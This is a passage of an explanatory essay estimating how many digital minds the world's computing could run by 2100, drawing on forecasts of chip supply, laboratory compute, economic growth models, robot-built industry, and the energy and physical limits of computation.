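The method also implies that the harder human-level AI is to train, the more copies there will be on the first day. In one of Davidson's examples, training takes 10^36 FLOP and uses a tenth of all the computing done that year. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP/s, another tenth of the year's computing could run about 3 trillion copies. This is one of the few calculations that gets to trillions directly. But doing 10^37 FLOP in a year would take the equivalent of about 300 trillion H100s running at full speed, 16 million times the number sold by the end of 2025. Better software could reduce the number needed.

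In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected chips to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards to run them at more than ten times human speed. He assumed the best models would cost about the same per token as they improved. That hasn't quite held, since GPT-5.6 Sol costs three times as much per token as GPT-5 did.

### Geniuses in a data center

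The best-known version of the idea comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He wrote that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, in line with the cluster sizes expected by about 2027, and that each instance would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on existing models, which could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds.

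The largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. It could run 600,000 digital researchers at human speed, at two and a half H100-equivalents each. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for about 1.5 million digital researchers.

The low end of Amodei's range is a million geniuses working at ten times human speed. They would need at least 25 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had bought by the end of 2025. If each genius needed no more computing than Epoch's median worker, 2.5 million H100-equivalents would be enough, and Hyperion could hold them all. Whether the geniuses fit in one data center therefore depends mostly on how much thinking each has to do.

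### What *AI 2027* forecast, and what has happened since

Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027 projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and that the leading AI company would use 15% to 20% of them. That company would devote about 6% of its computing, or roughly a million H100-equivalents, to running AI researchers. This would be enough to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed.

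A million copies at that speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 210 million people. Each H100-equivalent would therefore support about 50 researchers at human speed, compared with 0.4 under the guess used here and 4 for Epoch's median worker. Dean expected much more efficient algorithms and chips specialized for inference to make up the difference.

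Chip supply has kept up with the forecast so far. The last column of this table shows Epoch's estimate for 2025, then what would follow if sales grew 2.5-fold a year:

| End of year | *AI 2027* forecast, in H100-equivalents | Sold, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 136 million |

Dean forecast available chips, but the last column counts chips sold, so the comparison slightly overstates supply. Only 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025, slightly fewer than Dean forecast.

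Dean had expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold each year, limited mainly by memory and packaging (joining the memory to the processor). Companies have also spent more than he expected. He projected that they would spend $600 billion on AI data centers in 2026, whereas Epoch AI expected total AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year. After 2027, he thought a shortage of silicon wafers would slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

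The more doubtful part of the forecast is the software, which none of this tests. A company could have a million spare H100-equivalents in 2027 and still lack software that can run 50 good researchers on each one.

### What the laboratories actually run

A handful of companies own or rent the chips that could run digital researchers soonest. The table gives Epoch's estimates of the computing capacity five of them were using in December 2025, and the number of digital researchers each could have run if it had used that capacity for nothing else.

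| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Researchers at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 630,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 480,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 400,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 250,000 |

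The figure for OpenAI is one of the more reliable ones, because the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centers and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are less reliable, because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips but don't say how many go to the laboratories.

Together the five could have run about 2.5 million digital researchers. Working nonstop, these would put in as many hours as about 10 million people, which is close to the size of the human research workforce.

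Actual use is far lower. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal research platform. Even running nonstop, they would work only as many hours as about 126,000 people. At one to five agents per GB300, they would occupy between 15,000 and 75,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 1% to 6% of the computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and the company has added chips since.

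Agents can be useful even if they run on a small share of the chips. Serving customers pays for the chips, and both human and digital researchers need computers for their experiments. Even in the *AI 2027* forecast, where AI does nearly all the research, Dean gave only 5% to 10% of the leading company's computing to running the AIs, compared with 35% to experiments and 20% to generating training data. By those figures, for every chip that runs digital researchers, the company needs several more to run the experiments they design.

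However, use inside the laboratories is growing very quickly. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, because a laboratory that started with 3% of its computing on agents and doubled that share every month would be using almost all of its computing on them in about five months.

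The five laboratories could also take over chips that others use now. Together they probably had less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, open models and software for images, biology or robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, and Epoch AI projected what would happen if this continued. If the two started with 20% of the world's capacity and quadrupled their computing every year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. From then on, they could add digital researchers only about as fast as the world adds chips, or as fast as the computing each researcher needs falls.

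## How fast must computing grow to support a trillion minds by 2100?

If one mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a trillion minds need 10^27 FLOP/s, or a trillion H100-equivalents running at full speed. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the total has to grow 50,000-fold. That is 15.6 doublings in the 74 years to the start of 2100, or one every 4.7 years:

> 50,000^(1/74) ≈ 1.16, or about 16% growth a year

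Chips run below their peak capacity and are also used for other work. If digital minds can use only a tenth of the world's peak computing capacity, the total must grow 500,000-fold by 2100, or about 19% a year.

The same calculation works for other kinds of mind:

| Kind of mind | FLOP/s per mind | H100-equivalents for a trillion | Growth needed per year | If a tenth of capacity reaches minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
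| Epoch AI's median digital worker | 5×10^13 | 50 billion | 11% | 15% |
| AI researcher (rough guess) | 5×10^14 | 500 billion | 15% | 18% |
| Brain-based estimate | 10^15 | 1 trillion | 16% | 19% |
| Spiking emulation, high estimate | 10^18 | 10^15 | 27% | 31% |
| Emulation with detailed neurons | 10^22 | 10^19 | 44% | 48% |

The detailed emulation needs 200 million times as much computing as the digital worker, but the growth rate it requires is only about four times as high, because differences in the rate compound over 74 years.

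All of these rates are far below the current one. The capacity of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew that fast, it would reach a trillion H100-equivalents in late 2037 and be enough for a trillion detailed emulations by 2055.

The slower path roughly matches Shiller's forecast of hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050. Going from one billion in 2050 to a trillion in 2100 would take growth of about 15% a year.

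### Why a modest average can still fail

Current growth comes mostly from rising spending. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and the computing that a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives the 2.5-fold annual growth in new capacity. Leading AI supercomputers relied even more on spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their performance doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year, so performance per dollar grew only about 26% a year.

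Spending on computing can't outgrow the economy for long. Investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world GDP. If it grew 70% a year while the economy grew 3%, it would reach 10% of world GDP in less than five years and 100% in just over nine. Reaching a trillion H100-equivalents by 2037 would require spending around $300 trillion that year, about twice world GDP at that point.

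The companies paying for the computing are closer to their financial limits than the world is. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors. AI developers are still raising their spending quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI.

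At today's prices, a trillion H100-equivalents would cost about $28 quadrillion, more than 200 times the world's annual output. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow, puts the cost of an eight-chip server at about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. That works out to roughly $28,000 per H100-equivalent. For a trillion to be affordable, the price has to fall a long way and keep falling after spending levels off.

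How quickly the price of computing will fall is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, but that estimate covers only 2023 through 2025. Growth was just 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled annually as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average is similar over a longer period, since a GB300 delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016. Even this record covers only nine years, far fewer than the 74 the forecast must cover.

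### Memory, packaging and replacement

The equipment available to make chips also limits how many can be bought, however much money is spent. An AI chip needs an advanced logic die, which does the arithmetic, as well as high-bandwidth memory and packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of the main advanced packaging process in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

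Memory and packaging were therefore the main bottlenecks, and manufacturers are expanding both. Packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. If that growth continues, the next shortage will be of logic dies. AI chips could use about eight times as many logic dies as in 2025 before they took the entire existing supply. If their use doubled every year, that would happen in three years, about when Dean, in a forecast for *AI 2027*, expected a wafer shortage to slow production.

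After that, companies would need new chip plants. In 2025 the four designers used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers, and the industry sold about 13 million H100-equivalents, or around 30 per wafer. If chips last five years, keeping a trillion H100-equivalents running would require making 200 billion every year. Without better chips, that would take about 6 billion wafers a year, about 1,800 times the world's current advanced-wafer output. Even if each wafer yielded 100 times as much computing, production would have to be 18 times the current output.

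A chip's lifetime barely matters while sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, because chips more than five years old make up only about 1% of the total. It matters a great deal once growth slows, because with sales growing 3% a year, more than four-fifths of new chips would replace old ones.

### Four ways the century could go

The scenarios below all assume, optimistically, that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year through 2030. The world would then buy 1.3 billion H100-equivalents in 2030 and own about 2.2 billion. Almost seven of the 15.6 doublings would be complete, leaving nearly nine for the rest of the century. If chips keep improving at current rates, the 2030 purchases would cost around $8 trillion, or 6% to 7% of world product. Chips last five years in every scenario, and spending grows 3% a year after 2030 unless robots take over production.

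| Scenario | What happens after 2030 | Year it reaches a trillion minds |
|---|---|---|
| Growth falls to the economy's rate | Chips stop improving | About 2200 |
| Slow efficiency gains | Computing per dollar improves 10% a year | 2072 |
| Robots build the factories | Chips stop improving, but robots take over production in 2050 | 2061 to 2066 |
| Late emulations | Slow efficiency gains continue, and emulation arrives in 2080 | 2091, if memory keeps up |

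The first three rows assume each mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and the last assumes each emulation needs 10^16. All four assume every chip is used for minds and runs at full speed, so the dates are on the early side.

If computing growth slows to the economy's rate, the world will have about 49 billion H100-equivalents in 2100. That is more than 2,000 times the number sold by the end of 2025, but only a twentieth of what a trillion minds need. It would be almost enough for a trillion of Epoch's median digital workers if the chips could run at peak performance. At this growth rate, a trillion minds are therefore just about possible, but only if each needs no more computing than an AI doing office tasks in 2025.

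If efficiency gains are slow, a 5% annual improvement in computing is enough to reach a trillion minds in 2096. Epoch gives 30% a year as the historical norm, and that rate would bring the date forward to 2049. These dates assume that spending stays at 6% to 7% of world product. If spending instead stays near 1% from 2026 onward, a 10% annual improvement is enough to reach a trillion minds in 2088. If, in addition, only a tenth of the capacity is used to run minds, the date moves to 2106.

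A steady 10% for 70 years would improve chips about 800-fold. Whether physics allows that depends largely on how much energy each operation needs.

### Robots that build chip plants

The other way to get past the spending limit is for the economy to grow much faster. In an "industrial explosion", robots would build factories, power stations and more robots, and the economy would grow very rapidly. As in Hanson's em economy, a shortage of workers would no longer hold back growth, so most output could go into further expansion.

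*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimated the fastest rate at which all of US industry's equipment could reproduce itself, a quantity the mathematician John von Neumann first worked out. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used data on the equipment each industry owns and the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

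In a simplified economy where 100 machines can build 80 more a year and 10 wear out, the stock of machines grows 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. The full calculation covers about 400 industries at once, so it accounts for the steel in the machines, the ore in the steel and the trucks that carry the ore.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds one complication after another. These are the doubling times in years:

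| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Plus costlier mining and a cleaner grid | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus people consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

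According to the analysis, its result is in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including one that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published in 2025. The analysis assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers.

Robots don't add much to the doubling time because they pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a price of $100,000 and a payback time of under six months. It also considers machines that could reproduce as fast as fruit flies do, though nobody knows how to build them.

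The explosion would start slowly because today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the robot scenario, computing follows the same schedule from 2050 and then doubles every 1.2 to 2.2 years. Even if chips stagnated until 2085 and robots took over only then, total computing would still pass a trillion H100-equivalents before 2100.

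### Could robots multiply that fast?

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They looked at how quickly production grew in past emergencies, such as the Second World War, and at the factories and parts the robots would need.

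The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production is enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière concluded that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years. Much of the gap may exist because Denain and Rivière set aside the possibility of robots building robots, which drives growth in Binder's model.

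Robots also wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a condition for a robot population to grow without outside help:

> (robots built per robot per year ÷ share of robots retired per year) × e^(K × number of robots) > 1

K measures how much more productive each robot becomes as the population grows. Suppose K is zero and a tenth of the robots retire every year. If each robot builds 0.05 new ones a year, the ratio of new robots to retiring ones is 0.5, and the population shrinks unless people keep adding to it. If each builds 0.2, the ratio is 2 and the population grows. When K is positive, a population that is too small to sustain itself can start to grow once people have built enough robots. When K is negative, perhaps because materials are running short, growth eventually stops.

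Oil would run short before other materials. Building enough capital for an economy twice today's size would leave the world's recoverable oil 70% to 80% depleted, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and there isn't enough oil to build an economy five times today's size. Running everything on nuclear power, or on solar power with batteries, would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to around 1.5, before allowing for construction delays or consumption. Metals are less of a problem because aluminum can replace copper in most wiring.

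Computing could also grow faster than the rest of the economy. Data centers make up about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy in this analysis. Raising their share to 10% would allow 20 times as many chips with no increase in total output.

More seriously, the estimate may not apply to AI chips. The tables date from 2017 and group together businesses that make very different things. They can show that an economy has enough steel, but not whether one supplier of specialized equipment would delay every new chip plant. Most factories now take one to two years to build, and specialized machinery can take more than a year to arrive. The analysis allows for average delays, but a chip plant can't open until its last essential machine is installed.

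Binder doesn't think current AI is close to doing all of this work, and says his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He expects regulation to slow the robots but not stop them, because any country that allowed them would soon be vastly richer than the rest. That seems right for robots in general, but advanced chips are easier to restrict because so much of the supply passes through a few companies.

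### Emulations on hardware built for AI

If emulation arrives late, the hardware to run it will already exist. With slow efficiency gains, the world would have about 2.6 trillion H100-equivalents in 2080. A spiking emulation that needs 10^16 FLOP/s would use ten of them, so up to 260 billion copies of the first working scan could be running almost immediately. The number would reach a trillion in 2091. At 10^18 FLOP/s each, there would be only 2.6 billion copies in 2080 and a trillion by 2128.

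These figures cover arithmetic but not memory. Even by the lower estimate, one spiking emulation would fill the memory of about 4,500 Blackwell Ultra chips, which together have the computing capacity of around 11,000 H100s. If chips kept today's ratio of memory to arithmetic, a trillion emulations would not be possible until about 2147. Manufacturers could build chips with far more memory, but they would have little reason to do so before emulations existed.

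### What economists' models add

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) tries to predict how much the world would spend on computing, instead of assuming a figure. In this model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. Some of the computing trains AI that can do more tasks, and the rest runs digital workers who do those tasks. Their output pays for further investment.

Epoch's model suggests that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world product, about 50 times its level when the model was published, and that effective computing would be sufficient to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth would rise to between 2 and 20 times its usual rate of 3% a year. The investment of 6% to 7% of world product assumed for 2030 is modest by comparison.

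One standard objection to such forecasts is the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that machines can't do hold back the whole economy. GATE includes this effect, with a setting (ρ) for how well one task can stand in for another. At its default value of −0.65, unlimited free labor on half of all tasks would raise the economy's effective labor about threefold if everyone else stayed in their jobs:

> 0.5^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−1.54) ≈ 2.9

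If the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, the increase would be about sixfold. Both increases are limited, but a threefold rise over five years would mean growth of about 24% a year, which helps explain how partial automation can produce a boom.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, in the full model, economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt full automation is possible, and that displaced workers can't change tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

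GATE's weakest point is its account of investment. In the model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. Even when investors are uncertain and developers capture only part of the value, the best amount is 15% of world product, while actual investment is approaching 1%. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large, but they suggest that investors may be too cautious or that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They call its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE also assumes that software can replace people in every task without robots. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, still praised it as "a rich analytical framework."

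Many economists expect an outcome much closer to the first row of the scenario table. Daron Acemoglu, for example, has estimated that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years. Potlogea and Ho think neither confident skeptics of explosive growth nor confident believers in it have good enough evidence.

Physical work is a likely reason for slower growth. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines find physical tasks much harder to automate than thinking. While people still do the physical work, output follows this formula:

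> output = (computing ÷ computing needed per unit of mental work)^(1−β) × (productivity × hours of physical labor)^β

If β, the weight of physical work, is one half, 20% annual growth in computing adds only about 10% a year to output. In the paper's numerical example, AI automates mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These estimates are unreliable because the example puts the world's AI capacity in 2025 at 10^22 FLOP per year, when the chips sold by then could do about twice that every second. A realistic starting figure would cut the 92 years to two or three. The formula doesn't depend on this mistake, and it shows how reliance on human workers could limit growth for as long as robots can't replace them.

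*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the opposite extreme. In its model, using data to automate work leads to infinite output within a finite time, but only if the economy also keeps adding to its stock of machines and buildings. No real economy could produce an infinite amount, so the result is useful mainly for showing that software that automates work isn't enough unless people also keep building hardware.

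Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. This is his reply to economists who point to tasks that only people can do. He also measures physical output rather than GDP, which a shortage of nurses or teachers might hold down without reducing the number of chips. But if only people can install the equipment in a chip plant, training enough of them could take years.

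## How much energy would a trillion minds use, and what are the physical limits?

At today's efficiency, a trillion minds running at 10^15 FLOP/s each would draw about 670 terawatts. That is about 30 times humanity's total energy use, which averages about 20 terawatts, including the fuel in cars, furnaces and power stations. The estimate assumes one H100-equivalent per mind, at roughly 670 watts each. Epoch AI estimates that the 15 million H100-equivalents in its January 2026 count would draw over 10 gigawatts, which gives that figure, and an H100 at full load draws a similar 700 watts.

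The chips would therefore use more than 30 times as much energy as people now use for everything, and servers and cooling would add to that. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost nearly $600 trillion a year, about five times the world's annual output.

A trillion AI researchers, each running at 5×10^14 FLOP/s, would need about 330 terawatts if their chips ran at full speed. At 20% utilization, they would need 2.5 trillion H100-equivalents, which could draw up to 1,700 terawatts.

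The newest hardware is more efficient. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Kees van Berkel, 2026) describes a current rack that uses 120 kilowatts and does about 5×10^17 operations a second at 8- to 16-bit precision. Two billion of these racks could run a trillion minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each on 240 terawatts, though part of the saving comes from the lower precision.

### Waste heat

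Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 670 terawatts comes to about 1.3 watts per square meter. Human activity since 1750, mainly greenhouse gas emissions, has had a warming effect of a little under 3 watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square meter and eventually warms the planet by around 3°C, so an extra 1.3 watts might warm it by about 1°C. This warming would fade once the chips stopped running, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

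Nuclear and fossil power would add all of this heat. Solar panels would add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway, but they would need a large area. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a Google study (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a panel in the right orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy per year as one at mid-latitude. By that ratio, a panel on the ground gets an average of about 170 watts per square meter. If panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, supplying 670 terawatts would take about 20 million square kilometers of them, an area larger than Russia.

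Waste heat eventually limits any civilization whose energy use keeps growing. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates that growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. At that rate, humanity's energy use would only double by 2100 and take about 350 years to reach 670 terawatts. Waste heat is a problem for this century only if computing grows very fast and chips stay inefficient.

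### How efficient can conventional chips get?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a trillion brains would use 20 terawatts, as much as humanity uses now. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 35 times as much computing per joule as an H100.

Chips might eventually beat that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the best that CMOS, the technology in almost all of today's chips, could ever do. They added up two costs, for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

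> energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire takes up per volt. These are the ranges they considered possible:

| Quantity | Chips today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10^−16 to 10^−13 joules | 3×10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Wire length per transistor | About 240 nanometers | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
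| Capacitance per meter of wire | 2×10^−10 farads | 2×10^−11 to 2×10^−10 farads |
| Voltage | About 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

To estimate the number of switches, they started with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during any one operation, so the minimum is around 30. A chip also needs circuits to control the arithmetic, and the H100 seems to have about ten times as many transistors as its multipliers require, so they set the upper end at 3,000.

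Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

The H100's 1.4×10^12 FLOP per joule is for 16-bit arithmetic, so comparing it directly with the 4-bit limit would overstate the room for improvement, at more than 3,000-fold. Ho and colleagues assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, because a simple circuit for multiplying 16-bit numbers is about 16 times as large as one for 4-bit numbers. The limit is then 2.9×10^14 sixteen-bit FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Real chips suggest a smaller adjustment, since they do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, not four times. If energy rises in proportion to the number of bits, the room for improvement is about 800-fold.

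With the more cautious factor of 207, a trillion minds at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 3.4 terawatts, or between 0.7 and 17 terawatts allowing for the factor of five. Their waste heat would be less than 0.01 watts per square meter of Earth's surface. The electricity would cost about $3 trillion a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which a rich world could afford. If the minds could do all their work in 4-bit arithmetic, they would need only about 0.2 terawatts.

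The slower growth scenarios, in which computing per dollar improves 10% a year, or about 800-fold over 70 years, are also compatible with the limit. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for it would cost about $3,000. If the hardware became 800 times cheaper but only 207 times as efficient, the same computing would cost about $38 for the chip and $15 for the power. The total would still fall more than 600-fold, but electricity would make up over a quarter of it instead of a tenth.

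### When would chips reach the limit?

Between 1946 and 2000, the number of operations a computer could do per joule doubled every year and a half. Since then it has doubled about every 2.7 years, and graphics chips have kept to that pace. A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings, so chips would reach the limit in 2043, about 21 years after the H100's release. If the limit is off by a factor of five, that date would move by about six years. At the same pace, chips would match the brain's efficiency around 2036.

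Progress could stop well before then. In the scenarios where chips stop improving in 2030, they would be only about eight times as efficient as the H100. A trillion minds would then use about 90 terawatts, more than four times what humanity uses now, and the robots building the chip plants would also have to build power stations on the same scale.

Projections for the next few years are far below 3.4 terawatts. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that the world's data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. The 2030 figure is an average of 108 gigawatts across all data centers, including those that don't run AI. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) cites a projection that U.S. data centers will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, up from 176 in 2023. Power use would have to grow about 5% a year to get from 108 gigawatts in 2030 to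 3.4 terawatts in 2100.

### The Landauer limit

Physics allows far more efficient computers than CMOS does. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves a single state whichever it was. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the lost information has to reappear as heat. The least energy this takes is:

> energy per bit erased = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin (27°C), the limit is about 2.9×10^−21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4×10^−21, which is k × T without the ln 2.)

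To convert this to FLOP per joule, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. Ho and colleagues' range of 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation becomes 480 to 48,000 at 16 bits. If each switch erases one bit, and 4,800 is a typical number, a 16-bit FLOP takes at least 1.4×10^−17 joules. A trillion minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each could then run on 14 gigawatts, not much more than the world's AI chips drew at the start of 2026. The full range of switch counts gives 1.4 to 140 gigawatts.

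The next table gives the power, in terawatts, that a trillion minds of each kind would need at full speed.

| Kind of mind | FLOP/s per mind | Today's chips | Conventional limit | Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median digital worker | 5×10^13 | 33 | 0.17 | 0.0007 |
| AI researcher (rough guess) | 5×10^14 | 330 | 1.7 | 0.007 |
| Brain-based estimate | 10^15 | 670 | 3.4 | 0.014 |
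| Spiking emulation, high estimate | 10^18 | 670,000 | 3,400 | 14 |
| Emulation with detailed neurons | 10^22 | 7 billion | 34 million | 140,000 |

About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. A trillion detailed emulations would need most of that even at the Landauer limit, and nearly 200 times as much on the best conventional chips. Economic growth might produce enough chips for these emulations by 2100, but nobody could run them all on Earth. A trillion spiking emulations at the high estimate would also produce too much waste heat on conventional chips, at almost 7 watts per square meter, which is more than twice the warming effect of human activity so far.

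### Why real chips use so much more

At the Landauer limit, random thermal motion would keep flipping the bits. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy, and a conventional chip then throws that energy away as heat when the transistor switches. Moving data costs even more, as these figures from Ho and colleagues show (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules):

| Operation | Energy, in femtojoules |
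|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.000003 |
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One 16-bit FLOP | About 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from memory | About 5,000 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes more energy than 500 FLOP. When many instances share a model's parameters, batching lets them share the energy used to read those parameters, but the chips must read each agent's own record, or cache, separately. For an agent with 262,000 tokens of context on Kimi K2.6, the chips do about 64 billion FLOP per new token, which takes 0.01 joules, and read 8.6 gigabytes of cache, which takes about 0.34 joules. Reading the cache therefore uses over 30 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

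This suggests that the conventional limit is optimistic for AI agents. Ho and colleagues wanted an upper bound on efficiency, so they counted mainly the energy used by the short wires inside the arithmetic units and left out the energy used to move data to and from memory. Unless chip designers also make moving that data much more efficient, a trillion researchers with long records could need many times the 1.7 terawatts in the table.

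### Reversible and brain-like chips

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it has no minimum energy per operation. Engineers approximate this with adiabatic circuits, which charge and discharge their transistors gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply.

According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic in 1984 as a way to save energy, and about a dozen programs have since made adiabatic test chips. About as much power flows into one of these chips as into an ordinary one, so the saving depends on how well the power supply recycles that energy. A supply that lost 5% of the energy on each cycle couldn't cut energy use more than 20-fold.

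Reversible circuits also need extra parts to hold intermediate results and extra steps to undo them. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and compares this overhead with the energy saved. The bigger drawback is that adiabatic circuits save energy by running more slowly, with energy per operation falling roughly in proportion to speed. A chip that runs at a tenth of the speed uses about a tenth of the energy per operation, but its owner needs ten times as many chips to do the same work. At 2023 prices, that would mean spending an extra $270,000 on H100s to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible computing will make economic sense for digital minds only if chips become much cheaper relative to power.

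Brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips aim to reduce the energy used to move data. They keep each stored number next to the circuit that uses it, and they do arithmetic only when a signal arrives. Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to them because it assumes that memory and arithmetic are separate. For the agent on Kimi K2.6, eliminating data movement to and from memory could cut energy use about 30-fold. A spiking emulation might benefit even more, since most of its synapses are idle at any moment. But memory built into a processor takes up far more chip area per bit than separate memory does, and these minds need a great deal of memory.

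### Data centers in orbit

Several companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where solar panels get almost constant sunlight and waste heat radiates into space. Their immediate reason is that getting power on Earth takes a long time. Turyshev calculates that American data centers will need 17 to 46 gigawatts more in 2028 than in 2023, and says that grid connections and equipment often limit them more than energy supply does.

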